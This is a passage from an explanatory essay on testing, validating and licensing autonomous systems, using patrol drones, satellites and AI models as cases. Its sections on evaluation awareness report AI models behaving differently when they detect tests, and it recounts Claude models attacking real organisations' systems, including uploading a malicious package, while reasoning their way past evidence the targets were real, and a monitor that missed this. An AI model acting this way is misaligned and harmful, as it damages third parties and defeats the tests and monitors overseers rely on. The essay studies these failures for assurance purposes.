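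The risk of such a fault grows with each update. If each of ten updates has a 10 per cent chance of adding one, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Testing each update for 299 missions would take 2,990 missions. The engineers could instead combine the ten changes into one release and test that for 299 missions. If none failed, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that the release contained at least one such fault. But users would wait longer for urgent fixes, and if a mission failed, the cause could be any of the ten changes or an interaction between two of them.

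### Which old tests to repeat

A regression test is an earlier test that engineers repeat after a change to check that the change has not broken something that used to work. Tate and colleagues point out that it takes effort both to change a design and to justify fielding the changed version. They call the design of affordable regression tests an important research area but do not explain how to choose the tests.

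Engineers usually start by tracing which parts of the code a change affects, directly or through other parts. They then repeat every test that uses those parts, which can reduce 2,000 old tests to perhaps 100. This works well for ordinary faults but can miss emergent ones, because parts of a system also affect one another through the outside world. Suppose an update makes each drone land more gently, so that landing takes 40 seconds instead of 25. The code that chooses a pad is unchanged and does not use the landing code, so a trace would leave out its tests. Yet each pad now stays occupied for longer, which may make two drones meet over it. Engineers therefore also need to check how the change affects timing, space, power and radio traffic, and repeat the tests of anything that depends on them.

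Testers should also repeat tests that the system has failed before or only just passed, and some trials with the whole fleet. A random selection from the remaining tests can catch problems the testers didn't anticipate. If the update makes the system fail 100 of the 2,000 tests, 59 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 100. If it makes the system fail only one, the chance is 3 per cent.

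In a simulator, engineers can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same nights, with the same wind, battery charges and random numbers. If each version fails on 10 of 10,000 nights but only two of those nights are the same, the update has removed eight failures and added eight, which the totals alone would not show. Engineers can then examine each of the eight new failures and look for nights on which both versions passed but behaved differently. With ten drones, a small difference in timing soon changes every flight path, so it is better to compare summaries such as the closest approach and the smallest number of drones on patrol.

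Old tests cover only what their designers thought to check, so an update that adds a new capability needs new tests. A changed requirement may also make an old pass irrelevant. Regression tests become less informative when developers tune each update to the same ones.

### Systems that keep learning

A system that learns in use changes without an engineer modifying it. Tate and colleagues give the example of an autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing. Next time it might approach more slowly, brake more gradually and use more of the runway. That is sensible for the aircraft, but it keeps the runway occupied for longer. If the aircraft needs 70 seconds to clear the runway instead of 50, and the base lands one aircraft a minute, the next arrival will find the runway blocked. Tests run before the brakes overheated would not have shown this.

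If the drones learn something new every week, no version of the fleet lasts long enough for a useful test, because seven nights without a failure cannot rule out a nightly failure rate of 30 per cent. And if each drone learns separately, the fleet is no longer ten copies of one design, so the reviewer cannot simply add their records together.

Tate and colleagues propose limits on how much a system may learn and on where it may apply what it has learned. For example, the drones might adjust their charging threshold, but only between 25 and 35 per cent. Testers could then try the whole fleet at each extreme and some mixtures, but not every mixture, because ten drones with eleven possible thresholds have 184,756 combinations, even if it doesn't matter which drone has which. Limits also remove some of the benefit of learning, because the fleet could never reach a threshold of 40 per cent, even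 if that were best in winter.

How much testing a limit saves depends on what the system learns. In the companion volume, Davis and Strausberger compare three versions of an engine control. The first uses a fixed rule to adjust the fuel-air mixture to the temperature. The second improves that rule using its own record of fuel use, so testers have to test it at several levels of experience, along with the procedure that changes the rule. The third keeps refining the procedure itself, using temperature, humidity, pressure and anything else it measures. Davis and Strausberger warn that this could produce new relationships between the surroundings and the system's behaviour that traditional testing would not reveal.

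Limits do not remove the need for retesting, which Tate and colleagues say might be periodic, triggered by events, or both. Periodic retesting is simple to plan, but unwanted behaviour learned the day after a test can last until the next one. Retesting more often shortens that time but takes the fleet out of service more. In event-driven retesting, run-time monitors compare the system's decisions with a standard, and a unit is recalled when the mismatch exceeds a set threshold. If each of ten drones has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every night, the base will make about 36 unnecessary recalls a year. A higher threshold reduces that number but misses more real changes.

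If a retest shows that the system is fit for fewer missions than before, Tate and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to reset it to the version originally fielded. The owners then know which test record applies, but lose everything useful the system has learned since. The old version may also no longer suit its surroundings. For example, a fleet that had learned to cope with three new buildings would no longer take them into account when flying.

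An owner could avoid much of this by switching off learning in the field, collecting the data, retraining the system at a test centre and releasing the result as an update. Each release would then need the testing that an update needs, and all ten drones would stay identical to one another. But a drone that met a new kind of jamming couldn't adapt to it until the next release.

### Checking a simulator against live trials

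Most of these retests are practical only in simulation, so the reviewer needs reason to think that simulated nights resemble real ones. Testers validate a simulator by running the same cases in simulation and in live trials. They record the wind, the battery charges and the guards' commands for each live trial, and write down what the simulator predicts before they see the result. They then compare details such as waiting times, as well as passes and failures. If simulated drones wait four minutes for a pad on average and real ones wait six, the simulator leaves something out, even if every trial passed.

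A simulated failure rate can be far from the real one. The worst forecast that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low, although most were much closer. If a simulated failure rate of one in 10,000 were too low by the same factor, the real rate would be about one in 480. Their simulation was also easier in some respects than simulating a drone, because it used real conversations and the actual model, whereas a drone simulator has to imitate the air, the sensors and the guards as well.

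Agreement between simulated and live results on ordinary nights does little to validate a simulator for rare ones. If power cuts happen on one night in 500, a hundred live nights have an 82 per cent chance of including none, so the simulator could be completely wrong about power cuts without anyone noticing. Checking a simulated failure rate of one in 10,000 directly would mean flying about 30,000 live nights, which would make the simulator largely unnecessary.

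Testers can, however, create the rare cause instead of waiting for it. They can cut the power, start all ten drones with equal charges, and see whether the drones queue as predicted. Twenty such nights are a much better test of how the simulator treats power cuts than a thousand ordinary ones. Conditions too dangerous to create with a whole fleet may still be safe to test in part, for instance by putting one drone in a wind tunnel.

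Emergent behaviour needs a further check, because a simulator may be accurate for one drone and wrong for several. Air pushed down by a drone's rotors can disturb another drone below it. An engineer who validates the simulator only with single flights will never see this effect and may have had no reason to model it. The live trials used for validation should therefore include groups of drones, even if only small ones flown at safe distances.

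Davis and Strausberger suggest that simulation could support interpolation between tested conditions and, in some circumstances, extrapolation beyond them. Interpolation is easier to defend. If live trials in winds of 5 and 15 metres per second both match the simulator, the simulator is probably right at 10, unless the software switches to a different routine between those speeds. At 25, outside the tested range, the reviewer is relying on the engineers' understanding of wind. Tate and colleagues add that the simulator, the environment model and the automatic graders all contain errors, so they need testing too.

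### AI systems that can tell a test from real use

Test results would not carry over to the field if the system behaved differently because it was being tested, even if the test reproduced the surroundings perfectly. This could happen without the system being aware of the test. For example, a controller trained partly on a test range might learn to fly cautiously near the range's radio mast, and tests there would not show how it flies elsewhere. The problem is worse with language models, because they can often infer from the wording of a task that they are being tested.

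*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, so these results do not show whether they make the distinction unprompted. Smaller open models are weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 did better than chance, and that several of the better ones were mostly recognising the format of test questions.

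It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the effect can go either way. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, report that models that detect a test sometimes try to pass it, and sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, telling models that the question was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. When they weren't told, most of the models showed few clear signs of suspecting a test.

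Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests, 13 per cent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12 per cent when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average, but raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. A model's skill at recognising tests also did not reliably predict most of the study's other measures, so a tester cannot tell how far the results are off from a recognition score alone.

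Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then removed every detected mention of testing from one model's written reasoning. Its use of the style still differed by 7 percentage points between test and real use, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because they trained the models to do this, the study does not measure how common the problem is, but it shows that searching a model's reasoning for mentions of testing can miss it.

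### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models mistook the real world for part of an exercise or failed to check who owned their targets. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a piece of secret text on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

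In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and attacked. It stopped once it recognised its mistake, but usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

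When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, it thought that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

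The researchers then built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent and 33 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Every time, the model had described some part of the situation as fake. Because the situation was fake, these rates are hard to apply to real use. They are also probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The comparison between models is more useful, although Anthropic is cautious about the smaller differences.

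Anthropic had not predicted any of this from its pre-release tests, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries. The version without that practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it, and now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably contributed to the behaviour. A regression test can detect a small change only if it has enough trials and those trials include the situations in which the change matters.

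This is a developer's account of its own models, though a detailed one. Anthropic has signed an agreement to give METR, an outside evaluation group, wide access for an independent investigation.

### What recognition does to a sample

Statistical testing assumes that trials are a fair sample of the operational profile. For a system that can recognise tests, "looks like a test" is one more condition in that profile, and trials contain far too much of it. Suppose a model takes 90 per cent of trials for tests but only 5 per cent of real missions. It always behaves well in what it takes for a test and fails on 1 per cent of everything else. Then

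failure rate in trials = 0.10 × 1% = 0.1%

failure rate in use = 0.95 × 1% = 0.95%

Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of the missions it classifies as real, never fails in those it classifies as tests, and classifies one trial in ten as real. It has a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, a result that would normally rule out a 1 per cent failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. To rule out that rate for missions the model classifies as real, testers need 299 failure-free trials that it classifies as real, or about 2,990 trials in all. If it classifies every trial as a test, no number of trials can rule out that rate.

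Tests can also overstate the danger. A model that fails on 30 per cent of the tasks it takes for tests, and never otherwise, would fail 27 per cent of its trials and 1.5 per cent of its real missions. All its failures in use would come from mistaking a real situation for a test, as the Claude models at times said they had done.

Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable a test is and reporting this with the results. Testers can then remove obvious clues that it is a test, or build trials from records of real use, as Williams and colleagues did. That helps, but Li and colleagues still found clues. Transcripts from some models look more like real use than those from others, and replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference.

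Testers can also give the system the same task labelled "real", labelled "test" or unlabelled, and compare the results. A large difference is a clear warning that test results may not carry over to real use. A small difference is weaker evidence that they will, because the system may classify the task as real or as a test regardless of its label. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes, as Abdelnabi and Salem did.

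Testers can also require the system to behave acceptably however it interprets the situation, and count a harmful act as a failure even if the system describes the target as simulated. Their automatic graders need to follow the same rule. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when it ran without that reasoning.

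## Combining the evidence and deciding what use to allow

Suppose the engineers at the base stop the drones from choosing their own charging pads. A ground computer now reserves each pad for one drone at a time, and a drone may fly over a pad only while that pad is reserved for it. The commander has test results, simulations and design documents for the new arrangement, and must decide whether they support the claim that two drones will meet over a pad on no more than one night in a thousand.

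Tate and colleagues list three parts of an assurance case, which they call a dependability case: an explicit claim about dependability, evidence about whether the system can satisfy it, and a structured argument that links the two. The evidence may concern the product, as test results and proofs do, or the process used to develop it.

### A case for the charging pads

The argument can start by splitting the claim into parts that engineers can check separately. Two drones should be able to meet over a pad only if the computer reserves it for both, or if one goes there without a reservation.

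| Part of the claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer never reserves one pad for two drones | A mathematical proof about the reservation rules | The rules in the proof may differ from what happens at the base |
| A drone without a reservation stays away | 180,000 attempts on a test rig without a failure | The rig may lack something that the base has, such as gusts |
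| Two drones cannot meet in any other way | A design review and 100 live nights | The reviewers may have missed something |

Dividing the claim makes testing much faster. Supporting it at the base would take about 180,000 clean landings, or eight years. On a rig, engineers can order a drone towards a pad it has not reserved and see whether it stays away. If each attempt takes two minutes and ten drones work at once, each with its own pad, 180,000 attempts take 25 days.

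This saving depends on the third part of the claim. Suppose a drone is on a pad when its radio fails. After ten minutes of silence, the computer assumes that the drone has left and reserves the pad for another drone. The computer has reserved the pad for only one drone at a time, and the second drone has a valid reservation, but both drones still end up at the pad.

Engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that would overturn an argument. To answer this one, they could put a weight sensor in each pad, restrict the claim to nights when every radio works, or show that radios fail too rarely to matter. More attempts on the rig would not help, because those attempts test only whether drones without reservations stay away.

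Assurance cases of this kind began in the safety community. According to Tate and colleagues, checking only that developers had followed an approved process no longer seemed adequate for complex systems in aviation, medicine and civil engineering. *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*, a 2007 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, recommended evidence-based certification for critical software. It called for explicit claims, evidence to support them, and expertise in building dependable software. The committee considered testing indispensable but rarely sufficient for a claim of very high dependability, so developers need to explain why their tests are relevant to the claim.

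### Confirmation bias and invented percentages

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wanted analysts to try to show that the system was unsafe instead.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 illustrates the danger. The aircraft caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the hazards that led to its loss. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years.

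A second criticism concerns attempts to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. Suppose an argument has six steps, and an expert judges each to be 95 per cent likely to be sound. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six steps are sound is 0.95⁶, or 74 per cent. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent given for each step is also only a judgement. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for such calculations. They found little evidence that the methods were trustworthy, and showed that they could give implausible results.

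Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who defend assurance cases, answer the first criticism in *Assurance 2.0* by making the search for defeaters part of building the case. The people who write the case record each doubt and how they resolved it, and a reviewer can then look for doubts they left out. This helps most when the reviewer is independent and gets credit for finding problems. A written argument also gives critics definite claims to challenge, which a set of test reports does not.

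The criticism of confidence figures is harder to answer. Tate and colleagues would prefer confidence to be quantifiable, but they acknowledge that even the safety literature offers few concrete methods to build these arguments. A sensible compromise is to give numbers for the parts of the argument that rest on counted trials and describe the remaining doubts in words.

### What a proof covers

The proof about the reservation computer uses a simplified model of the fleet with three rules. The computer reserves only free pads, a drone flies over a pad only while it holds the reservation, and a drone gives up its reservation only after leaving. The engineers want to show that every drone over a pad is the only holder of that pad's reservation. They do this in two steps:

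1. They check that the statement is true at the start of the evening, when no drone is over a pad.
2. They show that if it is true at any moment, no single action allowed by the rules can make it false.

The proven property holds after any number of actions, in any order. The rules do not depend on battery charge, so the proof covers all ten trillion combinations of charge among the ten drones, more than any test programme could try.

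However, the proof applies only to the model. The model leaves out radio failures and the computer's ten-minute rule, which can free a pad while a drone is still on it. If the engineers had included that rule, the second step would have failed and they would have found the fault on paper. Gusts are harder to include, because the engineers would have to state how far wind can push a drone, and they could be wrong.

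The proof also doesn't show that any drone gets charged, so the engineers need a second proof that every waiting drone eventually gets a pad, and probably a third that enough drones stay on patrol.

Learned controllers are a more serious obstacle. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) judge in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that formal methods for neural networks remain limited to small state spaces and short periods, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft control. Engineers can often still prove properties of a simpler program around the network, such as one that blocks certain commands. Tate and colleagues advise committing to formal methods when choosing the system's architecture, because later changes may invalidate arguments that depend on the proofs.

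### Inspecting how a system decides

To explain why testers need to know how a system makes decisions, Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a robot sentry that shoots enemies who come too close. The two do much the same job. Everybody understands what sets off a landmine, so nobody needs a trial to learn that it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. But the sentry must somehow recognise enemies and judge their distance, and until testers know how it does this, they can't reliably predict what it will do in a new place.

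Porter and colleagues want testers to obtain a model of what drives the system's decisions and check that model before relying on it. If the software uses rules and categories that people can read, testers can start with the designers' choices. A neural network's internal processing has no obvious meaning to people, so testers have to infer a model from data on how the network responds. Building a system from modules with readable outputs makes this easier, but developers may find one large network easier to optimise.

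Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. It may have failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it as a tree, treated trees as passable, or planned a bad path. It may also have hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. A crash count does not distinguish between these causes, but they call for different decisions. A ban on driving in fog may be enough if the vehicle cannot detect trees in fog, but no restriction on the weather will help if it treats trees as passable.

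This kind of evidence can also make an imperfect system usable because, as Porter and colleagues point out, armed forces can plan around behaviour that is bad but predictable. But a model of a neural network may be wrong in the unusual conditions that testers care about. A complex system may also have too many readable rules for people to check whether they cover every situation.

Understanding one machine is also not enough to rule out emergent behaviour. The drones still met even though their original rule for choosing a pad was simple and readable.

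### When the monitor fails with the system

A run-time monitor is a separate mechanism that watches a system in use and intervenes when the system approaches or crosses a set limit. It lets engineers accept some uncertainty about a complicated controller, provided they can trust something simpler to stop it.

Hobbs and colleagues use "watchdog" for a program that warns when performance is likely to get worse, and "guardrail" for one that acts. A guardrail can compare the vehicle's present state with a fixed limit, or predict whether the vehicle's path will break one. It can then switch to a backup controller or make a small change to the original command. Small changes interfere less with the mission, but they require access to low-level controls, which may come from a different company.

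Suppose a system attempts a forbidden act on one mission in 1,000, and its monitor misses 1 per cent of attempts. If the two fail independently, a forbidden act gets through on

1/1,000 × 1/100 = one mission in 100,000

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the attempts have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a false satellite position that both the system and the monitor rely on. In 100,000 missions the system makes 100 attempts. The monitor misses all five with the shared cause and 1 per cent of the other 95, so about six forbidden acts get through instead of one.

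A monitor that missed only 0.1 per cent of the other attempts would reduce the total from 5.95 to 5.1. Giving the original monitor its own way of measuring position could bring the total close to one. Anthropic's monitor had a similar shared weakness in the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning.

Shared causes of failure are difficult to measure. Engineers can make forbidden attempts on purpose, and if the monitor catches 299 out of 299, they have good evidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of attempts of that kind. But those attempts may not include the false satellite position. For equally good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of the forbidden attempts the system makes by itself, they would need 59 such attempts, all caught. At one attempt per 1,000 missions, that would take about 59,000 missions. Engineers will therefore usually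 have to argue from the design that the monitor is independent, by showing that it has its own sensors, software and power supply.

A monitor may also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it does so on one mission in 200, it makes about five needless interventions for every justified one, and operators may start to ignore it or switch it off. A monitor also enforces only the limits it is given, so one for the pads would not have detected the empty fence.

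### A neural network that steers a satellite

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in space, in which operators do not trust AI systems that have had too little testing and will not allow much testing in orbit of systems they do not trust. In work published in October 2026, they tried to narrow the gap with a neural network that controlled where a small satellite pointed. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

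The team tested the network in increasingly realistic settings. They ran thousands of tests in a simulation based on textbook physics, then used a more detailed simulation. In ten tests, the network ran on the same type of processor as the satellite's, connected to a simulator that responded to its commands. Eight more tests added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. Finally, the network steered the real satellite in orbit.

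The processor tests revealed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated. They also showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. A test that fed recorded data to the processor could have missed the second problem, because recorded data does not change in response to commands.

In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target as the Sun approached, and stayed outside the 45-degree limit. The ground tests closely matched the flight, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparison is good evidence that the simulators represented the satellite's motion, but weaker evidence that they could have forecast the flight.

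The team also tried a watchdog called BetterNet, which used activity inside the network to predict whether the satellite would meet both pointing requirements. Its forecast began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the target requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That much warning would be useful, but one event cannot show how often the watchdog misses problems or gives false alarms.

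Hobbs and colleagues did not deliberately introduce hardware faults, and they left a full analysis of the guardrails to a later paper. The flight involved one satellite with no other autonomous spacecraft nearby, so it could not test for emergent behaviour between systems. Even so, they had good reason to start with pointing the satellite. A pointing mistake can cause a loss of power or communications, but that is easier to manage than a mistake in moving the satellite through space.

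### Licences that widen in stages

An evaluator can similarly allow a system to do easier work before harder work. A licence here means permission to use a system for stated missions in stated conditions. Tate and colleagues take it to mean that there is enough assurance for the purpose, not that anyone has proved the system dependable beyond all doubt.

They give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which can lead to collisions near trees, buildings and utility poles. They suggest these stages:

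1. The drone may fly in light wind over flat ground.
2. Separate licences allow stronger wind over flat ground, or light wind over ground with obstacles.
3. A general licence allows both together.

The second stage keeps strong wind and obstacles apart because each can be safe without the other. A drone that strays four metres in strong wind may do no harm over an open field. In light wind it may stray only one metre and pass safely two metres from a tree that it would hit in strong wind. Clean flights under the two separate licences, however many there are, would not show what happens in strong wind near obstacles, so the drone needs tests with both before the third stage.

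A licence can also limit how much the system does alone. Operators might control the drone closely at first, then let it plan a route for their approval, and later let it plan and fly without approval. Tate and colleagues hope that experience in the easier modes will add to confidence in the harder ones. They would start to field the drone once the permitted uses are valuable enough in themselves, such as taking pictures by day in fair weather.

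Maryland restricts teenage drivers on the same principle, since a new driver may be competent alone in daylight but not with friends in the car at midnight. Tate adds that people license a combination of car and driver for certain conditions. The car's roadworthiness certificate does not cover off-road military use, and the driver's licence does not cover motorcycles. A drone licence should likewise name the software version, the operators' training and the number of drones that may fly together.

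The comparison with driver licensing is weaker when the system changes. Drivers keep their habits from one day to the next, but a software update can change every drone in a force overnight. A drone's licence should therefore be suspended after a significant change until retesting shows that the old evidence still applies.

### When to widen, narrow or withdraw

Tate and colleagues say that experience in the field should help widen a licence, and they expect testers to combine it routinely with continuing developmental tests. But the licence determines what experience a system gets. If drones may fly only in winds below 5 metres per second, testers will learn little from 10,000 missions about how they behave in winds of 10 metres per second. The missions can show that the drones stay within their limits, that maintenance works and that the simulator is accurate in light wind. For stronger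 wind, testers still need supervised trials, or records of what the drones would have done.

The reports should include interventions as well as accidents. Suppose a force's drones complete 1,000 missions without a collision, but the monitor stops a forbidden act on 40 of them. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of attempts, we would expect about one forbidden act to get through every 2,500 missions. An evaluator who saw only the accident record might widen the licence while the drones' own decisions were getting worse.

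An evaluator would have good grounds to widen a licence if the system had a clean record of a length fixed in advance, had been tested in the new conditions, had needed few interventions, and had produced the results that the engineers predicted. A cluster of failures in one condition is a reason to narrow the licence. For example, if collisions happen only near power lines, the evaluator can ban flights there while engineers look for the cause.

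For failures without an obvious pattern, the evaluator needs a rule for when to narrow the licence. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 1 per cent, and the rule is triggered by three or more failures in 100 missions. A system that fails on exactly 1 per cent of missions has an 8 per cent chance of triggering the rule, while one that fails on 5 per cent has an 88 per cent chance. False alarms become more likely as the check is repeated, and over ten blocks of 100 missions, the system with the 1 per cent failure rate has a 56 per cent chance of triggering the rule at least once. The evaluator could therefore narrow the licence temporarily and investigate, without assuming that the system has become worse.

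A single event can justify withdrawing a licence if it is serious and nobody can explain it, because the evaluator then doesn't know which conditions to exclude. The same is true if a monitor fails to stop something it was supposed to stop, or if a fault returns after engineers said they had fixed it. Each of these events undermines the argument for the licence, even if the average failure rate is still within its limit.

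It has to be practical to withdraw a licence. If a base has dismissed its human guards because the drones patrol the fence, the commander may be reluctant to ground the drones whatever the evidence. Keeping some guards trained costs money, but it means the base can still patrol the fence if the licence is withdrawn.

### Four standards for "good enough"

Evaluators can agree about a system's failure rate and still disagree about whether to field it, because they use different standards. Suppose the evidence suggests that the patrol drones meet over a pad on one night in 500, and that each meeting causes $20,000 of damage. The expected cost is about $14,600 a year. The same drones flown remotely by human pilots would meet on one night in 200. Better sensors would cost $3,000 a year and halve the meetings, and the patrols prevent $60,000 of theft a year.

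| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed failure rate | No more than one bad night in 1,000 | Fail |
| Parity with people | No worse than human pilots | Pass |
| Risk reduced as far as is practicable | No reasonable improvement left to make | Fail until the engineers fit the sensors |
| Expected benefit against harm | Benefits exceed expected damage | Pass |

A fixed rate is clear and hard to adjust after the results arrive. It also lets the evaluator work out in advance how many trials to run. But someone must choose the number, and a strict limit can keep out a system that is safer than whatever people would use instead.

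Requiring the system to perform as well as human operators avoids that mistake, if there are good records of how people perform in the same conditions. An average can still hide important differences, such as the trouble Waymo's cars had at freeway closures despite their good injury record. It can also hide the risk that identical machines will all fail at once.

The third standard is common in British safety law, which requires many risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation may decline a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The sensors would save about $7,300 a year for $3,000, so the base should fit them. This standard can require improvements even to systems that already meet a fixed limit. But on its own, it could allow a very dangerous system if every improvement were expensive, so regulators often combine it with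 a maximum tolerable risk.

Weighing expected benefit against expected harm takes account of what is lost by not using a system, but it can also justify accepting many failures. If the drones prevented $60,000 of theft a year, they could meet three times a year before the damage cancelled out the benefit. This reasoning is more troubling when the harm is to people, especially if the benefits go to someone else.

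For weapons, setting a maximum failure rate for the most serious harms and requiring practicable improvements seems easier to defend than comparing totals. Directive 3000.09 does not specify which approach to use.

Tate and colleagues suggest that when a system first becomes capable and dependable enough to field, developers, testers and users will "know when they see it". People may judge usefulness this way, but it is a poor way to judge safety. Officials who have waited years for a system will be tempted to decide too early that it is ready, so they should set the safety standard before they see the test results.

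### Who decides at the Pentagon

The US military services run most of the tests and want the systems, so Congress created an independent office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check their work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the office's position a year later. According to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of the programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, but as of February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110.

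The services may still have tested the other 95 or so, and the figures do not show how many involved autonomous systems. But Scanlon reports that the staff cuts led to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Users can work around a weakness, and a licence can exclude the conditions that expose it, only if someone has documented the weakness.

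In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth after the office removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Officials with access can presumably still read the reports, but outside researchers can no longer easily compare a new system's record with those of earlier ones.

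The Pentagon also has specialist bodies that review the safety of weapons, lasers and software. Tate describes them as effectively certifying authorities, and wrote in 2019 that their work was poorly integrated with development and other testing. These bodies could provide some of the expertise for a licensing system, but they would have to consider effectiveness and interactions as well as safety.

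### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A reviewer may think a claim is probably true but find the evidence offered for it inadequate. The evaluation group METR took this position in October 2026 on whether Anthropic's models were likely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents something close to an assurance case. It divides its argument about this risk into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists doubts, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

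In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

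That last doubt is especially damaging, because a check is informative only if a dangerous system would probably have produced a different result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of dangerous ones pass a set of checks. A reviewer who starts 90 per cent confident that a system is safe will be only about 91 per cent confident after it passes.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and their conclusions did not change. Still, examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

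METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating research and development. For the August report, METR examined the same subject with much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

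Vague claims make such reviews harder. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but "expected harm is low" is much harder to check than a limit of one bad night in a thousand.

A decision-maker who accepts METR's judgement has grounds to keep using those models, but not to give later ones the same permission. If the risk was low mainly because the models could not do enough damage, the argument weakens as models become more capable, even if every test score stays the same. The permission should therefore name the models it covers and expire when a substantially more capable one replaces them.
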